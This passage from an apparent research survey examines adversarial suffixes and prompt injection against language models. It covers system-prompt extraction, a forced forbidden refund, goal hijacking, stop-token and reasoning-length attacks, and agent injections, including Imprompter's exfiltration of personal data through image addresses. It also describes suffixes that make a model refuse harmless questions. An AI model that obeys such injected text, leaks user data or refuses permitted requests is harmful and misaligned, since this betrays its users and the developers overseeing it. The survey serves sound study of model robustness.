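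The average overlap with a target sentence was 80% on InternLM-20B and 41% on Llama-2-70B-chat. The search had white-box access to each model, and nobody tried these suffixes on a real dealership's chatbot.

The suffixes for the 7B model are full of misspelled pieces of the target, such as words for "gladly", "complete" and "bank details". When the search could use only punctuation and symbols, the score fell to about 10%. The same restriction didn't weaken the suffixes that make the model repeat its system prompt. A likely reason is that the wording of the refund offer isn't in the context for the model to copy, so the suffix has to supply it.

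A real dealership had already faced similar trouble in 2023, without any gibberish. As Serpa and colleagues recount, a user told the sales chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville to agree with anything the customer said. The chatbot then accepted one dollar for a 2024 Tahoe as a "legally binding offer", and the company that supplied the chatbot withdrew it.

### Replacing the user's task

A chatbot's user can also be the victim of an attack. In another demonstration, Geiping and colleagues imagined a user who finds some Chinese text, can't read it, and asks a chatbot to translate it. The text is an adversarial suffix made only of Chinese characters, which a Chinese speaker would recognize as nonsense. Llama-2-7B-chat responded to the request with a web address the attacker had chosen.

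One of the addresses, a link to a video, had probably appeared in the model's training data. Another was completely new to the model, so the suffix can't have worked just by triggering recall of a familiar link. The suffix tokens also came from a set of only 700 Chinese characters, none of which appear in a web address. The attack is therefore a clearer case of control through obscure input than the refund, where the suffix contained much of the answer.

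That suffix served one fixed request. In goal hijacking, the general form of the attack, a suffix replaces the user's task with the attacker's. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, searched for 128-token suffixes that would make a model give one fixed reply to any request. A typical target reply was a false warning that the user's device was at risk, with a link to a fraudulent site. Huang and colleagues tested ten such targets on 1,000 ordinary requests and counted only exact matches.

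| Model | Exact-match rate, average over ten targets |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 93.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.3% |
| Guanaco-7B | 80.9% |

A plain instruction to ignore the request and print the false warning worked only 6.3% of the time, compared with 39.9% when the sentence to print was "Water is good". Whether the models follow a plain instruction therefore seems to depend partly on the content, although two sentences are too few to be sure. All of the optimized suffixes had malicious targets, so the experiment can't show whether harmless targets would have been easier to force.

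In the experiment, a suffix's success depended heavily on the contexts used to optimize it. A suffix optimized for a single request worked on other requests only 0.6% of the time. One optimized on 50 requests that all asked for health advice in slightly different words worked on 5% of the test requests, compared with 92.6% for one optimized on 50 varied requests with the same target.

Huang and colleagues used white-box access to search for suffixes separately on each of the four models, and didn't test whether the suffixes work on other models. An attacker would also need some way to put the suffix into other people's messages, for example by controlling software between the user and the model.

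### Ending a reply, or never ending it

A chat model ends its turn by producing a special token, and the software stops when that token appears. The token is an output like any other, so an attacker can search for suffixes that trigger it. Geiping and colleagues used random requests as contexts and found 16-token suffixes, one of them containing no letters, that make Llama-2-7B-chat end its reply immediately, whatever the user has asked.

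An empty reply is only a nuisance in a chatbot, but it could interrupt an agent working through a long task. Geiping and colleagues note that if suffixes that force empty replies still work on future systems, people might use them to shut down an agent they no longer control.

To make replies longer, the researchers optimized a suffix with "Hello There", repeated 24 times, as the target string. They found this more effective than searching for a suffix that makes the stop token improbable. With 64 optimized tokens, the average reply grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. The longest of 50 ordinary replies was 178 tokens.

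Very little of this output was the target string. Llama-2 started on the repetitions, then drifted into gibberish and didn't stop. Optimizing for that string thus served to push the model out of the pattern of an ordinary chat reply, after which it no longer ended its turn at a sensible point. Any operator could contain the damage by capping reply length.

Reasoning models offer a less conspicuous way to waste computing power, because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, used GCG to find ten-token suffixes that lengthen this reasoning without spoiling the answer. Their loss had three parts:

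- The first was a token-forcing loss on a very long piece of reasoning, restricted to the 1% of its tokens that depended most on the prompt.
- The second rewarded words that often open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
- The third penalized the tokens that end the reasoning and the reply.

They tested the suffixes on two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, with 50 school mathematics problems. The average length of the reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens on the Llama version and from 169 to 1,531 on the Qwen version. Ten random tokens had almost no effect on the length. Accuracy rose from 70% to 92% on the Llama version and from 82% to 88% on the Qwen version. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 50 problems, but the suffixes clearly didn't stop the models from solving them. A user would still see a correct answer,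 and only the operator would notice the higher computing cost.

The search required white-box access, but some of the suffixes also worked on commercial systems of the time. Those found on the Qwen version raised the average output of OpenAI's o1-mini from 456 to 1,103 tokens, and that of o3-mini from 386 to 982. They lengthened the full DeepSeek-R1's output by about 20%, while suffixes found on the Llama version slightly shortened it. Si and colleagues suggest that suffixes transfer better between models that divide text into tokens in the same way, as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen do. That can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes had their largest proportional effect on OpenAI's models, which use a different tokenizer.

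Geiping and colleagues also searched for suffixes that make Llama-2-7B-chat refuse whatever the user asks, and found several that can make it refuse even harmless questions. GCG was invented for the opposite purpose, to make models answer requests they would normally refuse. Most of the suffixes contain words such as "bomb", "murder" or "guns", so the model may have been reacting to those words as a harmful request.

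### Agents that use tools

An agent reads emails, calendars and web pages, any of which may contain text from an attacker. An attack that uses such text is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker wants the agent to take an action, such as sending an email to a particular address, not just print a sentence.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests optimized injections in simulated workplaces where the agent can send messages, move money and book travel. In one case, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contains an injection, and the agent sends an email for the attacker instead of answering. A program then checks whether the email was sent, so the attack doesn't count as successful if the agent only announces the action.

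Hofer and colleagues left the attacker's instruction in plain English and used GCG to optimize only the tokens before and after it. Their target string was a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the instruction, which worked better than targeting the exact computer command. The agent's context already describes the available tools and how to call them, so the injection can rely on that information, much as a suffix that leaks a system prompt relies on the prompt being in the context.

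On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts. A method that needs no access to weights succeeded in 45.2%. In that method, a second language model writes readable injections, observes how the agent responds, and revises them. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower score to the instability of its search within a reasonable computing budget. Against GPT-5, the readable injections succeeded about 5% of the time, and those optimized on small open models didn't transfer.

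An earlier attack, *Imprompter* (2024), did reach deployed agents. It used the weights of open models to find unreadable prompts that make an agent misuse its tools. One prompt made LeChat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, pick out personal details from the user's conversation and put them into the address of an image. When the chat page tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker's server. The full attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, and similar prompts worked on ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot.

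The programmer Willison (2024) reports in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that Mistral has since restricted the images that LeChat can display. Data can no longer leave by that route, whether or not the model still writes the address. Willison thinks the main novelty was disguising the instruction. Attackers had already used readable instructions to send data out through images, but a user could tell what those would do, while an unreadable one could pass for an obscure technical trick.

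### Images

Text is awkward to search this way because GCG has to jump from token to token. In an image, a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, so a program can follow the gradient directly and adjust thousands of pixels at once.

Geiping and colleagues write that the first attempts to optimize inputs against modern language models worked only on models that also accepted images or sound. One early study they cite, *Image Hijacks* (2023) by Bailey, Ong and colleagues, is about images that control the behaviour of models that take both pictures and text. Later work with images produced some of the same effects as adversarial suffixes. Si and colleagues describe "verbose images", published in 2024, which make such models take longer and use more computing power to respond. *Imprompter* also includes image versions of its attack on agents.

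Optimized inputs can also control a model when the input has no tokens to choose from, and the search is easier in that case. This control is therefore not a quirk of rare tokens or of how models divide text.

### What the inputs overrode

These cases differ in what the model would otherwise have followed. The table sorts them on that basis and shows where each attack worked.

| What the input overrode | Forced behaviour | Where it worked |
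|---|---|---|
| A developer's instruction | Reciting the system prompt | Llama-2 and Vicuna (white-box); applications on Poe |
| A developer's instruction | Granting a forbidden refund | Llama-2 and InternLM (white-box) |
| A user's task | Giving a web address instead of a translation | Llama-2 (white-box) |
| A user's task | Giving one fixed reply to every request | Four open 7B models (white-box) |
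| A user's task | Misusing tools for an attacker | Qwen3-4B (white-box); LeChat and ChatGLM |
| The chat format | Ending the reply at once | Llama-2 (white-box) |
| The chat format | Running on into gibberish | Llama-2 (white-box) |
| A trained preference | Refusing harmless requests | Llama-2 (white-box) |
| A trained preference | Reasoning for far too long | Two small reasoning models (white-box); o1-mini and o3-mini |

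Some cases belong in more than one group. Huang and colleagues forced models to give fixed, malicious replies, which overrode both the user's task and the models' training against harmful text.

Most of the others involve no safety value. The refund reply would be correct at a dealership that allows refunds, and reciting a system prompt is fine if the developer is happy to publish it. In both cases, the suffix overrode the priority that the developer's instructions have over the user's. A reply that stops too early or runs on for thousands of tokens is a malfunction, and it doesn't suggest any change in what the model treats as harmful.

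The agent cases come closest to involving a safety value, because sending someone's personal details to a stranger harms that person. But an agent may also send personal details at its user's request, for example to book a flight. To behave well, it has to judge who made a request as well as what the request is.

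## What "controllable" means and what has been proved

The claim that a user can make a model write anything has four versions, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Suppose the target is a string of ten random tokens and the model is Llama-2-7B-chat.

- Some input makes the model print the string. This is very probably true, because a prompt can contain the string and ask the model to repeat it.
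- A short input is enough. If the prompt has fewer than ten tokens, this is false for almost every such string, because there are far fewer short prompts than strings.
- Someone can find a working input with a reasonable amount of computing. When Cherepanova and Zou used GCG to search for 20-token prompts, they succeeded on fewer than 3% of random strings.
- Ordinary wording works. Here it probably does, since a request to repeat the string is ordinary wording. For other outputs, such as a story with a particular degree of formality, ordinary requests often fail.

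Input-space controllability means that each of a wide range of chosen outputs has some input that produces it. It doesn't imply that the input is short, readable or easy to find. A successful search or request proves that a working input exists, but an input can exist that no known search would find. A search can also find a jumble of tokens that works where every natural request fails.

### Reachable sets

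Control theory, a branch of engineering, studies how far an outside signal can steer a system, as an autopilot steers an aircraft. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applied its definitions to language models. The system starts from a text x₀ that the controller can't change. The controller adds a sequence of tokens u, and the model writes an output y by greedy decoding.

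- An output is reachable from x₀ if some u makes the model write it immediately afterwards. (Typing the output in the model's place doesn't count.)
- The reachable set R(x₀) contains every output that is reachable from x₀. Rᵏ(x₀) contains those that the controller can reach with at most k tokens.
- A model is output controllable if, from every starting text, its reachable set contains every possible string of tokens.
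- A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of starting texts and wanted outputs if Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε. In words, at most a share ε of the wanted outputs is out of reach with k tokens.

No real model is output controllable in this strict sense. A real model has a limited context window, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and for long enough outputs there are more possible strings than inputs. K-ε controllability is more useful because it limits the number of steering tokens, allows for some failures and applies to a particular collection. If a model is 10-0.03 controllable on some collection, ten tokens or fewer can steer it to at least 97% of the outputs in that collection. On a harder collection, the percentage may be much lower for the same model.

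### What ten tokens can reach

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. They tried to make a model continue each passage with a chosen token by placing a prompt of up to ten tokens before the passage. They built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each step, and used GCG for prompts of four to ten tokens. The three models were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as chatbots.

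| Wanted next token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that follows in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 that the model finds likeliest | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any token in the vocabulary, drawn evenly | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the easiest test, because a model trained on such text often already ranks the true next token near the top. The third row is closest to forcing an arbitrary output, and the search failed there more than half the time.

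A prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely one. Improbable targets were harder to reach overall, as they were when Cherepanova and Zou forced whole sentences, but among the tokens that the search did reach, the original ranking was a poor guide to how long the prompt had to be.

All these percentages are lower bounds, because the searches were brief and may have missed prompts that work. Each search ran GCG for 34 steps, while Zou and colleagues used 500 in their main comparisons. The share of failures also fell roughly exponentially as the prompt grew, so longer prompts would probably have produced more of the target outputs.

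The experiment differs from an attack on a chatbot in several ways. It forced only one token, while an attack usually has to force many in a row. The models had not been trained to refuse. The control tokens also came before the fixed text, whereas an adversarial suffix comes after it. Bhargava and colleagues chose that order partly because it matches the position of a system prompt.

Showing that an output is out of reach requires a proof. The proof concerns self-attention, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens available to that position. The proof starts with the layer's output for the fixed text alone and measures the part of it that points away from the wanted output. Each control token can offset this deviation only up to a limit, which depends on the layer's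 weights, the fixed text and the size of the vectors that represent the tokens. If the deviation is more than k times that limit, no k control tokens can produce the wanted output.

The limit grows in proportion to k, so it rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer. It also applies only to a single attention layer and an exact output vector. A complete model has many layers with other operations between them, and it only has to rank the wanted token first. The proof therefore doesn't show that a particular chatbot will never print a particular sentence.

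### A limit from counting

Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit that does hold for a complete model. Under greedy decoding, each suffix produces exactly one output from a given starting context. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, there are |V|ᴸ suffixes of L tokens and |V|ᵀ possible targets of T tokens. The share of targets that some suffix can reach is therefore at most

|V|ᴸ / |V|ᵀ = |V|ᴸ⁻ᵀ

When L is less than T, this share is tiny. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so nine-token suffixes can reach at most one in 32,000 of the ten-token strings, and eight-token suffixes at most one in a billion. Allowing all shorter suffixes as well raises these limits by about 0.003%.

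We can also express this limit in terms of information. Specifying one token out of 32,000 takes log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so specifying ten random tokens takes about 150 bits. The model and the rest of the prompt contain no information about a string drawn at random, so the suffix has to supply all 150 bits.

The limit also applies when outputs are sampled. For any suffix, at most one string of a given length can have a probability above one half, so the number of targets of that length that can be made to appear more often than not is at most the number of suffixes.

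The published failures on random strings have another cause, because the prompts in those experiments were longer than the targets. Longer prompts allow more possible prompts than targets, but many different jumbles of tokens lead to the same reply, such as a polite question about what the user meant, which leaves fewer suffixes for other outputs.

The count also doesn't rule out a short suffix for any particular string, because it shows only that most long strings have no short suffix that produces them. Text that the model has memorized, or that is already in its context, can be much longer than the suffix that produces it. An agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" is a single short target, and a great many suffixes may lead to it.

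### Behaviours with a small probability

Often the searcher doesn't need an exact string, because any rude reply or usable set of instructions would do. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about behaviours rather than exact strings. They score every sentence on some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes.

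The theorem treats the model's probability for any text as a mixture of two components:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The weight α is greater than zero.
- P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. As P₋ writes a text, each new sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the average logarithm of the ratio is greater than some number β.

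It follows that, for any small number ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs no more than about

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model will continue like P₋ are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^β. Suppose α is one in 485 million, so ln 1/α is 20, and β is 10. These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Two sentences then bring the odds to about even, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Training that made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence to the required length.

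The result extends to three common defenses. A system prompt made of well-behaved text increases the required length of the adversarial prompt roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer samples n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the adversarial prompt needs another (ln n)/β sentences.

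To test the mechanism, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to be disagreeable, then prompted the original model with sentences the copy had written. After about three of these sentences, the original began to write disagreeably too, roughly as the theory predicted. A default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that an alignment method that weakens a behaviour without removing it isn't safe against adversarial prompts. This conclusion requires more than a positive probability of the behaviour. For example, if a model makes one sentence in a million rude, at random and regardless of context, no prompt can make rudeness more likely. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it has no persistently rude component. If it had one with a fixed weight α, the probability of a long unbroken run of rude sentences would be about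 α or more, but in this model that probability shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

Real language models pick up the style of their context, so the assumptions are plausible for many behaviours, but they are hard to check because there is no known way to extract P₋ from a model. The fine-tuned copy was only a stand-in for it, and the experiments covered agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, not dangerous instructions. The guarantee also applies only to the next sentence, so the model might recover afterwards.

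In the experiments, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

The prompts in the proof and the experiments are sentences in the style of the unwanted behaviour. They are more like prompts that draw a model into a role than like GCG suffixes, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will output any particular string.

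### Why a transformer can reach every vector

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) argued early on that chatbots are controllable, but they assumed surjectivity. They restricted the claim to "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that a person might have posted on the internet. They proved only that the function that computes the model's next output must be surjective if a user can control the last few tokens of a conversation, and that a stronger one-to-one condition is enough to guarantee control. They also noted that their account can't predict what a model will do with gibberish, so it doesn't cover most adversarial suffixes.

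Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved surjectivity, but for the vectors inside a model. Each token enters a transformer as a vector, called its embedding. A stack of blocks transforms the vectors, and the final vector at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Most modern transformers build their blocks from steps of the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

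Here f is the main transformation, such as an attention layer. LN, or layer normalization, rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters f. The "+ x" is a residual connection, which adds the original vector to f's output.

The argument is easiest to see in one dimension. LN limits the size of what enters f, and f is continuous, so f(LN(x)) stays within some bound M. The graph of g therefore stays within a fixed distance of a straight line. As x goes from far below zero to far above it, so does g(x), and because g is continuous, it takes every value in between.

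In higher dimensions, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous function from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point that the function maps to itself.

1. Choose any output vector y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)).
2. The length of F(x) is never more than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of that radius into itself.
3. By Brouwer's theorem, there is a point x* with x* = y − f(LN(x*)).
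4. Rearranging gives f(LN(x*)) + x* = y, so the input x* produces the output y.

The same proof works for a sequence of vectors. A chain of surjective functions is also surjective, so the result extends to the whole stack of blocks.

The proof requires f to be continuous but does not depend on what the model has learned, so it applies equally to a model before safety training, after it, or with random weights. The residual connection matters more. Jiang and Haghtalab show that an ordinary attention layer without one is not surjective for a substantial range of weights.

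If an input can produce any final vector, it can make the model choose almost any token. The exceptions would be tokens whose embeddings are placed so that no final vector ranks them first.

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2 with 45 texts. Twenty were sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2's training, and 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. For every text, ordinary gradient descent found input vectors that made the model output it, even for the kind of strings that GCG almost never forced from Llama-2. The search took about ten seconds per token.

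### From free vectors to typed prompts

The test on GPT-2 was easier than an attack on a chatbot because the optimizer could use any vector as an input, while a typed prompt can only use the embeddings in the model's table. Llama-2's table has 32,000 of them, isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the vector x* from the proof will almost never be one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab state that, for this reason, their theorems don't apply directly to prompt-based attacks.

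The optimizer could also choose a separate input vector for each word of the output. A chatbot's user chooses only the prompt, and after that each new token depends on the ones the model has already written.

Another of their theorems deals with this second difference. It allows any vectors as the prompt but lets the model take two steps by itself. The first step produces a vector b₁, which becomes the next input, and the second step produces a vector b₂. Each block passes its input forward through the residual connection and adds only a bounded amount to it, so over the whole stack the distance between b₁ and b₂ can't exceed some constant C. No prompt can produce a pair of vectors further apart than that, so the two-step process isn't surjective, whatever the weights.

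This theorem doesn't show that a typed prompt can force every two-token reply, nor does it identify a reply that typed prompts can't force. A real chatbot turns b₁ into a token and feeds back that token's embedding, while the theorem assumes that b₁ itself is fed back. The desired token also only has to rank first, and the second vector may be able to move far enough to make any token do so. The theorem doesn't compare C with the distances that matter for ranking tokens.

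The results for typed prompts come from other arguments. Short prompts cannot produce most long strings, because there are far fewer short prompts than long strings. Longer prompts can produce a great many, since a model can copy text from its prompt.

Surjectivity has more direct consequences for systems whose inputs are continuous. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for a common type of image generator, every image has some starting noise that leads to it. For a common design of robot controller, nearly any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that would cause it. An attacker may still be unable to supply the required input, since a camera can't record every possible combination of numbers.

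Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that an input that forces a given output may exist without anyone being able to find it, and that the attacker has to know the desired output in advance. Someone who forces a model to print dangerous instructions word for word must already have them. Forcing only an agreeable opening doesn't require having the instructions.

### Control by ordinary requests

Most people steer models by asking for what they want. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, measured how well this works. The inputs were requests built from templates, and the reachable sets contained measurements of the reply, such as its length or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, a value counted as controllable if the requests could reach it from at least 90% of the starting conversations.

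They estimate reachable sets by sampling many requests and recording the results. If there are N possible outcomes, the number of samples must be at least N and at least

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

to find every outcome that occurs with probability p or more, with confidence 1 − δ. For ten outcomes, 104 requests are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every outcome that occurs at least 5% of the time. An outcome that never appears is therefore one that these requests produce rarely or not at all. Some other input may still produce it.

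In the main experiment, the researchers asked three small open models for stories with a given formality score. A separate model scored each story, and the researchers then told the model that wrote it whether the story was too formal or too informal, giving the requested and measured scores. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole scale after five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

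A model can produce every degree of formality across many conversations and still miss the requested degree in each one. Qwen3-4B matched the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09. But the models often overshot, going from too formal to too informal, even though they received feedback on how far off they were.

The controllable part of the scale grew with model size across versions of Qwen from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Without examples, however, the largest version still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, while choosing a formality at random would miss by 0.33.

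Results on the other tasks varied widely.

| Requested property | Result |
|---|---|
| Text: an even or odd number | Gemma3-4B followed requests almost perfectly |
| Text: a string of 1 to 10 characters | Gemma3-4B followed requests almost perfectly |
| Text: average word length from 2 to 10 | Harder, with Gemma3-4B well ahead |
| Image: 0 to 20 objects of a given kind | The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of about 3.5 objects |
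| Image: an object in a given position | Worse than counting objects |
| Image: a given colour saturation | Not controllable |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends on the model, the task and the way of asking. They add that their guarantees hold only for the requests, starting conversations and measurements they chose. They tested small language models, and control improved with size, so the figures don't indicate how controllable today's leading models are.

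These results are compatible with those of Bhargava and colleagues. Templated requests are a tiny part of all possible inputs, so an output that none of them produces can still be produced by some other prompt. Before running the formality task, for example, Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some inputs produce stories at both ends of the scale. A user could also write a story with the desired formality and ask the model to repeat it.

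Models often failed to turn a request into the right result. To write a story with a formality of 0.3, a model has to infer what style the scorer would rate at 0.3. GCG doesn't rely on the model to interpret a request this way, because it chooses tokens only by their measured effect on the loss.

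## Whether safety training makes some outputs harder to force

Although GCG runs the same way for every target, it may not succeed equally often on all of them. Safety training lowers the probability of harmful text. If it does so for every prompt, forcing a harmful sentence should take a longer suffix or a longer search than forcing a harmless sentence of the same length and surprisal. If there is no such difference, safety training has not made harmful text especially hard to force.

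### Toxic sentences and encyclopedia sentences

The best available comparison comes from the gibberish prompts of Cherepanova and Zou. A quarter of their 800 targets were toxic strings, including threats and profanity, from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The table compares these strings with the Wikipedia sentences. It shows the rate of exact matches and the rate of close successes, which are outputs that a separate model scores above 0.9 for similarity of meaning to the target.

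| Model | Toxic, exact | Wikipedia, exact | Toxic, close | Wikipedia, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 66% | 83% | 80% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77% | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 55% | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| Llama-2-13B | 42% | 30% | 44% | 33% |

The toxic strings were easier to force on all four models by the exact measure. With 200 sentences in each group, chance could produce a gap of about 9 points, so it could explain the 6-point gap on Vicuna-13B, but the other three gaps are too large to dismiss. The gap almost disappears on Vicuna-7B and reverses on Vicuna-13B by the looser measure. Wikipedia sentences contain many unusual names, and a reply that gets one name wrong fails the exact test but can still pass the looser one. The results are therefore good evidence that toxic strings were no harder to force, but weaker evidence that they were easier.

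The other two sources support the same conclusion, since headlines and emails had much lower exact-match rates than toxic strings on every model. Safety training doesn't teach a model to avoid sentences about meetings or mortgages, so something else must have made those targets hard to force.

Surprisal is the most obvious factor that could hide a real barrier against toxic text. The two sources that were easiest to force were also, on average, the least surprising to the models, so the toxic strings might have been even easier to force without a barrier. Length could also hide a barrier, because success falls so steeply with length that a difference of a few tokens between the sources could matter as much as their content.

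### The same sentences after a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou also measured how probable each target became when the prompt simply asked the model to repeat it. Here are the average losses per token on the Llama-2 models, where a lower loss means a more probable target.

| Model and prompt | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain request | 1.90 | 1.92 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
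| Llama-2-7B, gibberish | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B, plain request | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 2.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, gibberish | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.19 | 0.45 |

On both models, the toxic strings were the least probable of the four sources after a plain request but the most probable after gibberish. On Llama-2-7B, the typical probability of a token in a toxic string rose from 8% to 62%, a larger rise than for the Wikipedia sentences.

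This reversal is more informative than the success rates because it involves the same sentences under two kinds of prompt, so their length and wording can't explain why the order changed. The most likely explanation is that safety training made the models repeat toxic text less often when asked for it in ordinary language, and that this effect didn't carry over to prompts unlike anything in the training data. Cherepanova and Zou draw a similar conclusion from the success rates.

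The evidence has weak points. After a plain request to Llama-2-7B, the emails were nearly as improbable as the toxic strings, so safety training can't account for all of the 2.50. The gibberish figures may also leave out failed searches. The reversal doesn't appear on Vicuna, where emails were less probable than toxic strings under both kinds of prompt.

### Printing a toxic sentence and answering a harmful request

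In these experiments, the user's message was only gibberish, so the models had no harmful request to refuse. The experiments tested whether the models avoid toxic wording in general, and printing an insult does not help anyone do harm. Refusal training mostly teaches models how to respond to a request, and overcoming that response could be harder than forcing a rude sentence.

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on Vicuna. It forced the exact harmful string in 88 of 100 cases and made the model comply with a harmful request in 99 of 100. Many different replies count as complying with a request, but only one output matches a given string, so these results don't show that refusals are easier to overcome than strings are to force.

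A model can also produce the forced opening without going on to say anything harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes universal GCG suffixes optimized on 25 harmful requests for each of three models. On two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the suffixes produced agreeable answers about something else, such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Replies to the requests used in the optimization had an average harmfulness below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that a model can print the entire target and then continue safely.

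The Qwen result has two possible explanations. Safety training may have made the harmful content harder to force than the agreeable opening. Or the search may just have found that changing the subject was the easiest way to lower its loss, much as Zou and colleagues had feared when they put a restatement of the request in their targets. Telling these apart would require running the same search with harmless requests and checking whether the model changed the subject just as often.

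### What a matched experiment would need

A fair test would use pairs of targets that differ only in whether they are harmful, such as "You should poison your neighbour's dog" and "You should photograph your neighbour's dog". Both sentences in a pair would have the same number of tokens and about the same surprisal.

The surprisal has to come from the base model, before safety training. If safety training makes harmful sentences more surprising, that increase is part of the barrier, and matching the sentences on the trained model's surprisal would remove the very effect that the experiment is looking for. It also helps to run the searches on both versions of the model, because harmful sentences might be harder to force for reasons unrelated to safety training. If L is the average loss that the search reaches within a fixed computing budget, the size of the barrier is

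B = (L_harmful − L_harmless) on the safety-trained model − (L_harmful − L_harmless) on the base model

A clearly positive B would mean that training had made harmful text specifically harder to force. A B close to zero would mean that training had made either all text harder to force or none of it.

A careless set-up could easily hide the effect, as two findings by Beyer and colleagues show. Llama-2 begins every reply with an invisible space token. When the researchers ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-chat for 250 steps, it succeeded on 91% of harmful requests if the target included that token and on 63% if it didn't. On Llama-3.1-8B, success ranged from 71% to 85% across set-ups that a researcher might reasonably choose. Comparing the two kinds of target would therefore require identical templates, token filters and budgets.

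The number of targets also matters. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. By a standard calculation, a study needs nearly 400 targets of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success rates, or somewhat fewer if the targets are closely paired.

A second part of the experiment would use prompts containing requests that the model refuses. Some requests would be harmful, and others would be harmless but forbidden by an arbitrary rule, such as a system prompt that bans discussing cooking. Comparing the suffixes that overcome each kind of refusal would show whether refusals based on harm are any harder to overcome.

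No published study appears to have run either part. Huang and colleagues, who forced fixed replies to every request, compared one harmless sentence with a malicious one, but only with plain instructions. *SecAlign* (2024), a paper on making models ignore instructions planted in the data they process, includes a similar comparison as a side test. In most of the paper's tests, the attacker tried to make a model begin its reply with "Hacked". On models without the paper's defense, plain-language attacks succeeded more often with "Serendipity" than with "Hacked", and less often with "Hello World". The target's content and length may both matter, but three phrases are too few to separate their effects, and the comparison didn't include search-based attacks.

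### Suffixes that force a refusal

If safety training makes some outputs harder to force, it should do so for harmful answers and not for refusals. We can test the refusal side with the suffixes that Geiping and colleagues used to make Llama-2-7B-chat refuse even harmless questions. These suffixes range from a few words to several lines. The replies sound like ordinary refusals, and some name an offence that nobody had in mind. In one, the model declines to help with making harmful items, "including Nazi masks".

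In the shorter suffixes, the dangerous words appear next to a call to action, such as "instructions" or "tutorials". Geiping and colleagues think these suffixes partly reveal what Meta's trainers cared about, which is useful because Meta kept the training examples private. The longer suffixes are harder to read.

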